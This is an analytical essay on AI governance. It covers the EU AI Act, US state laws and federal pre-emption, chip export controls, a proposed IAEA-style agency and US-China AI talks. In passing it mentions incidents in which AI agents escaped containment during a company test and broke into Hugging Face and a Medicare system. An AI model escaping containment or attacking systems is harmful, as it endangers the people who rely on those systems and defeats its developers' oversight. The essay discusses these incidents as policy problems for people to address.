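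Research is the hardest exemption to get right. The EU Act exempts models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market. Ansari cites legal research concluding that the Act still covers internally deployed systems, with only narrow exceptions. But it isn't clear whether a test like OpenAI's in July would be exempt. A broad exemption would apply to the activity that has caused some of the worst known incidents.

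### Enforcement so far

These laws don't have much of a track record yet. The New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect. Under the EU Act's original timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models only in August 2026, a year after those developers' duties began.

California has had the most time to enforce its AI law, SB 53, but its November lawsuit against OpenAI relied on much older law. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it probably doesn't count as a loss of control under SB 53. A legislature could respond to the attack by removing the injury requirement, which would add very little burden for developers.

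### Should federal law replace state law?

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws on the same subject. Technology companies would prefer one national standard. Schruers argues that conflicting rules are especially hard on small businesses and may drive some services out of a state. For example, some laws make websites verify users' ages while others restrict the data needed to do so.

The CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. He attributed $561 billion of that to extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure relies on the association's own assumptions. The same analysis counted 131 state AI laws in 2025, but most of them presumably have nothing to do with training frontier models.

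The complaint about conflicting state laws is fairly weak for frontier safety. Davis Wright Tremaine says the laws in California, New York and Illinois are substantially harmonised and amount to a de facto national standard. A company could meet all three incident-reporting deadlines by following the shortest. The case for one standard is stronger for hiring software or chatbots, where state laws differ more and many small firms have to comply.

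Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, defends the states as "laboratories of democracy". He wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and the states to handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. The National Governors Association recommended a similar division in November, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

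Fiefia has a personal reason to distrust Washington. His own bill would have made large frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts that the White House told Utah's senate leader in a February 2026 letter that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the state senate. The letter had no legal force, but it seems to have been enough to stop the bill.

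The administration has also tried to hold back state AI laws without a statute. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them, and he denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal regulation and so have no effect. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replies that neither the president nor the commission can erase a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

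Butler is right that an executive order can't repeal a state law, but pressure can still lead a state to change one. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a weaker version in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

Some members of Congress have tried to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. A draft bill of June 2026 proposed a three-year freeze on state laws about developing models and twice-yearly audits for the largest developers, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Fiefia, who later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI," and 202 other state legislators signed a letter against the bill.

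The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. It would leave alone ordinary laws and rules about how people use AI, but the pre-emption would still cover most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the pre-emption and objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

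In exchange, the bill would give developers and the public a set process for emergency orders, which no state offers. The commerce secretary would have to give reasons for each order and state what would end it. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary would have to justify either at a hearing if the developer asked for one. The June order against Anthropic could have lasted just as long under the bill, but the company would have known what it had to fix. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe, though officials could still try to cite a different reason.

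On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main authors, published a new outline that would replace only weaker state laws. Stricter ones would stay in force, as Butler had wanted. This "floor" protects the states' freedom to experiment, but someone has to decide which law is stricter. If a state required a short report within 72 hours and Congress required a detailed one within 15 days, each could plausibly claim that its law was more protective.

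### Congress and the White House since October

The White House has mainly relied on voluntary measures. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force, which will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence*, 2026). The companies that signed the White House accord met officials in December and agreed to announce by the end of the year how they will put their internal controls in place (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

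Congress has not yet passed a law that binds every AI developer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to write bills and respond quickly to incidents.

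LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act has been in committee since July. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first. Trahan may reintroduce it without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who hadn't agreed to her changes by the end of November. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her new version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. These duties would cover internal work that regulators can see under California's and New York's laws only through the company's own reports.

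Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, so they would need at least four Republicans to get past a filibuster and 11 to override a veto by Trump. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Butler said he didn't expect anyone to sign a federal AI law within a year, and Fiefia wasn't confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive one in that time.

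## Can rules hold across borders?

An American law can bind every AI developer in the United States without binding any in China. Critics of national rules think such a law could leave Americans worse off. If it slows American companies, the most capable AI may come from a country with weaker limits, and Americans would face the same dangers with less say over them. The problem resembles the game between two companies, except that no legislature can fine both players.

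### How a national rule could backfire

A strict rule could drive developers abroad. Suppose American companies carry out 80 of the world's 100 frontier training runs, and each run carries one unit of risk in the United States or two units elsewhere. The total risk is 120 units. A law that halves the risk at home reduces the total to 80. But if 27 of the American runs then move abroad, the total rises to 120.5, slightly more than before the law.

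Companies couldn't easily move a third of their training because their data centres cost billions of dollars and need huge amounts of electricity. A law can also still apply to a company that moves work abroad, if it covers every developer that has its headquarters in the country or sells there. The more serious worry is that American companies stay where they are and foreign rivals overtake them.

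How quickly a foreign rival catches up depends on what the rule delays. Suppose American developers are six months ahead. If each model must be reviewed for two months before release, they lose two months of sales but can keep working on the next model, so they keep their lead in development. Now suppose they must also wait two months before using a new model to develop the next one, as Dario Amodei proposed in November, and each generation otherwise takes three months. Each generation then takes five months, so they advance at 60% of their old speed. A rival advancing at that old speed catches up after 15 months.

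The calculation assumes that work on the next model stops completely during the wait, and that the rival doesn't rely on copying American models. If either assumption is wrong, the lead lasts longer. But the objection is stronger against limits on development than against limits on release. This is awkward for supporters of general rules, who need limits on development to prevent accidents like the July attack on Hugging Face.

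### China's own rules

Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow binding rules since August 2023, although people who raise the objection often assume that only American developers would be restrained. In China, a service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment, and its provider has to register it with the authorities. The national internet regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

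A technical standard from February 2024 set pass marks for the assessment. A model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. This is closer to Hinton's pre-release approval than anything American federal law requires of a chatbot.

But the Chinese rules are largely about political control. They forbid content that undermines state power or socialist values. They also exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so they wouldn't cover an internal test like OpenAI's in July. The rules show that China's government can bind its developers when it wants to, but not that it already protects anyone from escaped agents.

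Some of China's leading AI experts supported stronger safety measures at a forum in Hong Kong but rejected calls from OpenAI and Anthropic for a slowdown, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, wanted restrictions to target systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. They don't speak for the government, but their remarks suggest that China is more likely to agree to safety standards than to a shared limit on the pace of AI development.

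### Which dangers cross borders

Foreign competition is a poor excuse for leaving everyday products unregulated. If a chatbot encourages children to harm themselves, or a hiring program rejects qualified applicants, the government can apply the same rule to every company that sells such a product in the country. A Chinese seller gains no advantage in that market from looser rules in China.

Domestic rules are much weaker against misuse, because a criminal in Ohio can download an open-weight model from China.

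Loss of control falls in between. No Australian rule about products sold in Australia would have stopped the Medicare breach, but an American rule might have. Suppose the United States and China each independently have a 2% chance per year of causing a disaster, for a combined chance of just under 4%. If an American rule halves the American risk, the combined chance falls to just under 3%. The rule removes about a quarter of the danger without China's cooperation, as long as it doesn't make China race faster or take more risks.

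### Making foreign companies comply in order to sell

A large market's rules can spread to other countries. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect", because companies often follow European standards everywhere when making a separate product for Europe would cost more. The effect also requires a market too valuable to abandon. An AI company can fairly easily block a feature in one region, but it can't train a separate frontier model for every country.

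Italy has tried to enforce privacy law against both an American and a Chinese AI company. In March 2023 its privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. The service returned four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check. In January 2025 the regulator ordered a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, after its owners said that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The order could restrict the app, but Italians could still download the model's weights.

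Control over market access also gives a government little power over models that a company hasn't put on sale. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, said in October that the EU AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI, according to CNA. The Act gives Europe strong leverage over companies that want European customers, but an escaped agent can reach a European hospital even if its developer sells nothing there.

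### Controlling chips and data centres

Governments could put pressure on developers earlier by controlling the chips they need. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which countries that make advanced AI chips would sell large quantities only to countries with adequate safety rules. A country that wanted to attract developers by having no rules, as tax havens attract money, would then have trouble getting the chips.

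An agreement on the most advanced AI chips would need only a few countries at first. Belfield notes that many steps in making these chips each depend on one to three companies, and that the key firms are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Only about 1 in 400,000 chips is of this kind, so the agreement wouldn't affect phones or ordinary computers. Stockpiling wouldn't help a country for long, because newer chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive.

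To enforce the agreement, governments would need to know where the chips are and roughly what they are doing. Belfield discusses several methods, which could reveal some things but not others:

| What inspectors want to know | How they could check | What they still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Does the registered owner still have the chips? | Ask to see a random sample | Whether other chips never entered the register |
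| Are the chips in the right country? | Send coded questions and time the answers | Who is renting them, and what for |
| Are they busy with a job nobody declared? | Give random chips a task they can finish in time only if they are free | What the undeclared job is |
| Could they form a cluster for frontier training? | Limit how fast the chips can exchange data | Whether developers have found ways round the limit |

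Random checks work well against large-scale smuggling. If 1% of a million registered chips have disappeared, inspectors who ask to see 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

The timing method works because light covers only about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of whoever sent the question. A slow answer proves less, because the network may be busy. A chip diverted from Europe to China would answer tens of milliseconds late, not the few microseconds Belfield gives, so the method is more practical than he suggests.

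None of these methods can show whether the resulting model is safe. Inspectors could confirm that a data centre had run a declared training job and still miss that its agents had found a way onto the internet. To judge safety, they would have to inspect the tests too, and companies would worry about exposing their secrets. Belfield recalls that American drug companies had the same worry in the 1990s, when they lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons.

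The United States already restricts chip sales to China, but mainly to preserve its lead. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence, and they are ordering few, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Renting is a way round chip controls because the chips never enter China.

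Controls like these give China no reason to adopt better safety rules, because it wouldn't get better chips in return. Belfield's agreement would offer it that exchange. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks the Chinese are ordering few H200s because they want to build their own supply, and he says they are probably many years behind. If he is right about both, the United States has leverage now but will gradually lose it. The controls have left Chinese companies with fewer chips, but they have still built open-weight models not far behind the best American ones.

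Belfield suggests that chips could eventually need regular permission from abroad to keep working. That would make enforcement very effective, but it would also give China another reason to avoid American chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in a weaker chip. Nvidia denied that there were any.

### Does the nuclear comparison work?

Belfield's agreement would support an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safeguards and uses inspections to check whether countries follow them. The AI agency would write common standards for frontier models, check compliance and help other countries share the benefits. The arrangement copies the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries may export nuclear material only to places where IAEA safeguards apply.

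Belfield answers three common criticisms of the comparison:

- Countries don't agree on how dangerous AI is. He replies that government testing will produce the evidence they need.
- AI is intangible software. He replies that training it isn't intangible at all, because it requires enormous data centres that other countries can detect.
- The IAEA has failed. He replies that most assessments consider it remarkably successful.

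His second reply is only half convincing. A trained model is a file, so a thief can copy it, unlike a bomb. Nuclear inspectors also have a fairly stable quantity to look for. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. But the computation needed for a given AI ability keeps shrinking. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training across many small sites.

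The third reply depends on how much failure people can tolerate. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, although North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a bomb. An AI treaty with a similar record could greatly reduce misuse. But that record would not be good enough if a single defector's system could escape and do irreversible damage everywhere.

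International inspections can also be slow to set up. The IAEA began work in 1957 but agreed its model for inspections only in the early 1970s. An alternative proposed by the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues might be quicker, because an international body would certify each country's rules and leave most inspections of companies to that country. Aviation works somewhat like this. But certification requires countries to trust each other's governments more, and the United States and China lack that trust.

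Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Such an agency would stop the allies from undercutting each other, but it wouldn't resolve the objection about China. Chip controls would have to keep China far enough behind that the allies could be cautious without being overtaken.

### What scientists and OpenAI want

In their letter of 13 October, Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body, a much smaller request than a nuclear-style treaty. The body would set containment standards for models with strong hacking abilities and keep a register of serious incidents. Developers would at first have to keep these models physically disconnected from outside networks. Nichols (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that developers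 would have to tell the body about every containment failure, and that the reports would eventually become public.

This would be easier for rivals to accept than a limit on progress, because a disconnected model can still get smarter. One drawback is that a developer can't fully test how a model uses the internet while it is disconnected. A public register could also embarrass companies and show attackers which methods work, so a delay before publication makes sense. The scientists wanted developers to tighten containment immediately while governments worked out the rest.

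Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a more powerful "technology stability board" that would also regulate the release of models. Smaller countries have good reason to want such a body, since they bear the risks of frontier AI but host few of the companies that develop it.

On 21 September, OpenAI called for a US-led coalition on AI safety (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). It wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to work with other countries on technical standards (*OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards*, 2026). The standards would also cover AI systems that improve themselves.

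On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also proposed industry-wide limits. Developers would have to show that they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour before building a more powerful one. OpenAI said that its own pause in September had been costly and that common standards would let companies be careful without falling behind, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

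One of OpenAI's suggested yardsticks is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that consistently gives the correct piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. Developers can measure perplexity during training, and it tracks ability more directly than the amount of computation. But like a compute threshold, it doesn't capture the extra reasoning a model does before it answers. OpenAI wants to use it alongside other evaluations.

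American leadership on international AI rules makes some sense, because most frontier developers are American and the U.S. government has influence over the chip supply. But China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, its foreign ministry said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). President Trump may not want the United States to lead either. He has said the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

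### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and China are at least talking about AI, and held their first dialogue on it in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese statement called it AI.

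A hotline between the US and China could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, the Chinese government might think it was under attack. But the two sides haven't publicly defined an "incident" or said who would answer the call. Technology analyst Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The US government can't warn China about an incident it doesn't know about, and OpenAI was slow to report the Medicare breach.

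Both sides also have to be willing to take each other's calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The latest reported agreement came from a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Xi and President Biden similarly said in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The reported Shenzhen agreement places no limit on what companies may build.

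Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese state media account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported, and Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

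### Would a shared danger be enough?

Hinton is more hopeful about cooperation to prevent an AI takeover. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2025, he said countries wouldn't work together against cyberattacks or autonomous weapons, because they want to use these against each other. But no government wants AI to take over, so he thinks they will cooperate to prevent it, much as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to avoid nuclear war. He suggested that national institutes share research on making AI benevolent without revealing how they make it smarter.

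Rivals can share an interest in avoiding a disaster and still risk it by racing if they disagree about how likely it is. Suppose a government values winning the AI race at 10 and puts the harm from losing control of AI at 100. If racing raises its chance of winning by 50 percentage points, that gain is worth 5, so the government will race unless it thinks racing adds more than 5 percentage points to the chance of disaster. A government that trusts Hinton's estimates might stop, while one that trusts LeCun's probably wouldn't. Joint testing could help even without a treaty, by giving both sides the same evidence.

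Sharing safety research may also be harder than Hinton suggests. The methods that taught models to follow instructions made them safer, but also made ChatGPT much more useful. Better monitoring would let a company trust its agents with more valuable work. A government that shared these methods might help its rival catch up.

Cold War history supports both answers. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. But in 1987 it agreed with the United States to eliminate a class of missiles, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them while inspectors from each side checked the other. Inspectors can count advanced chips, as they did missiles, but a dangerous test inside an AI laboratory, like work on biological weapons, may look the same from outside as ordinary research.
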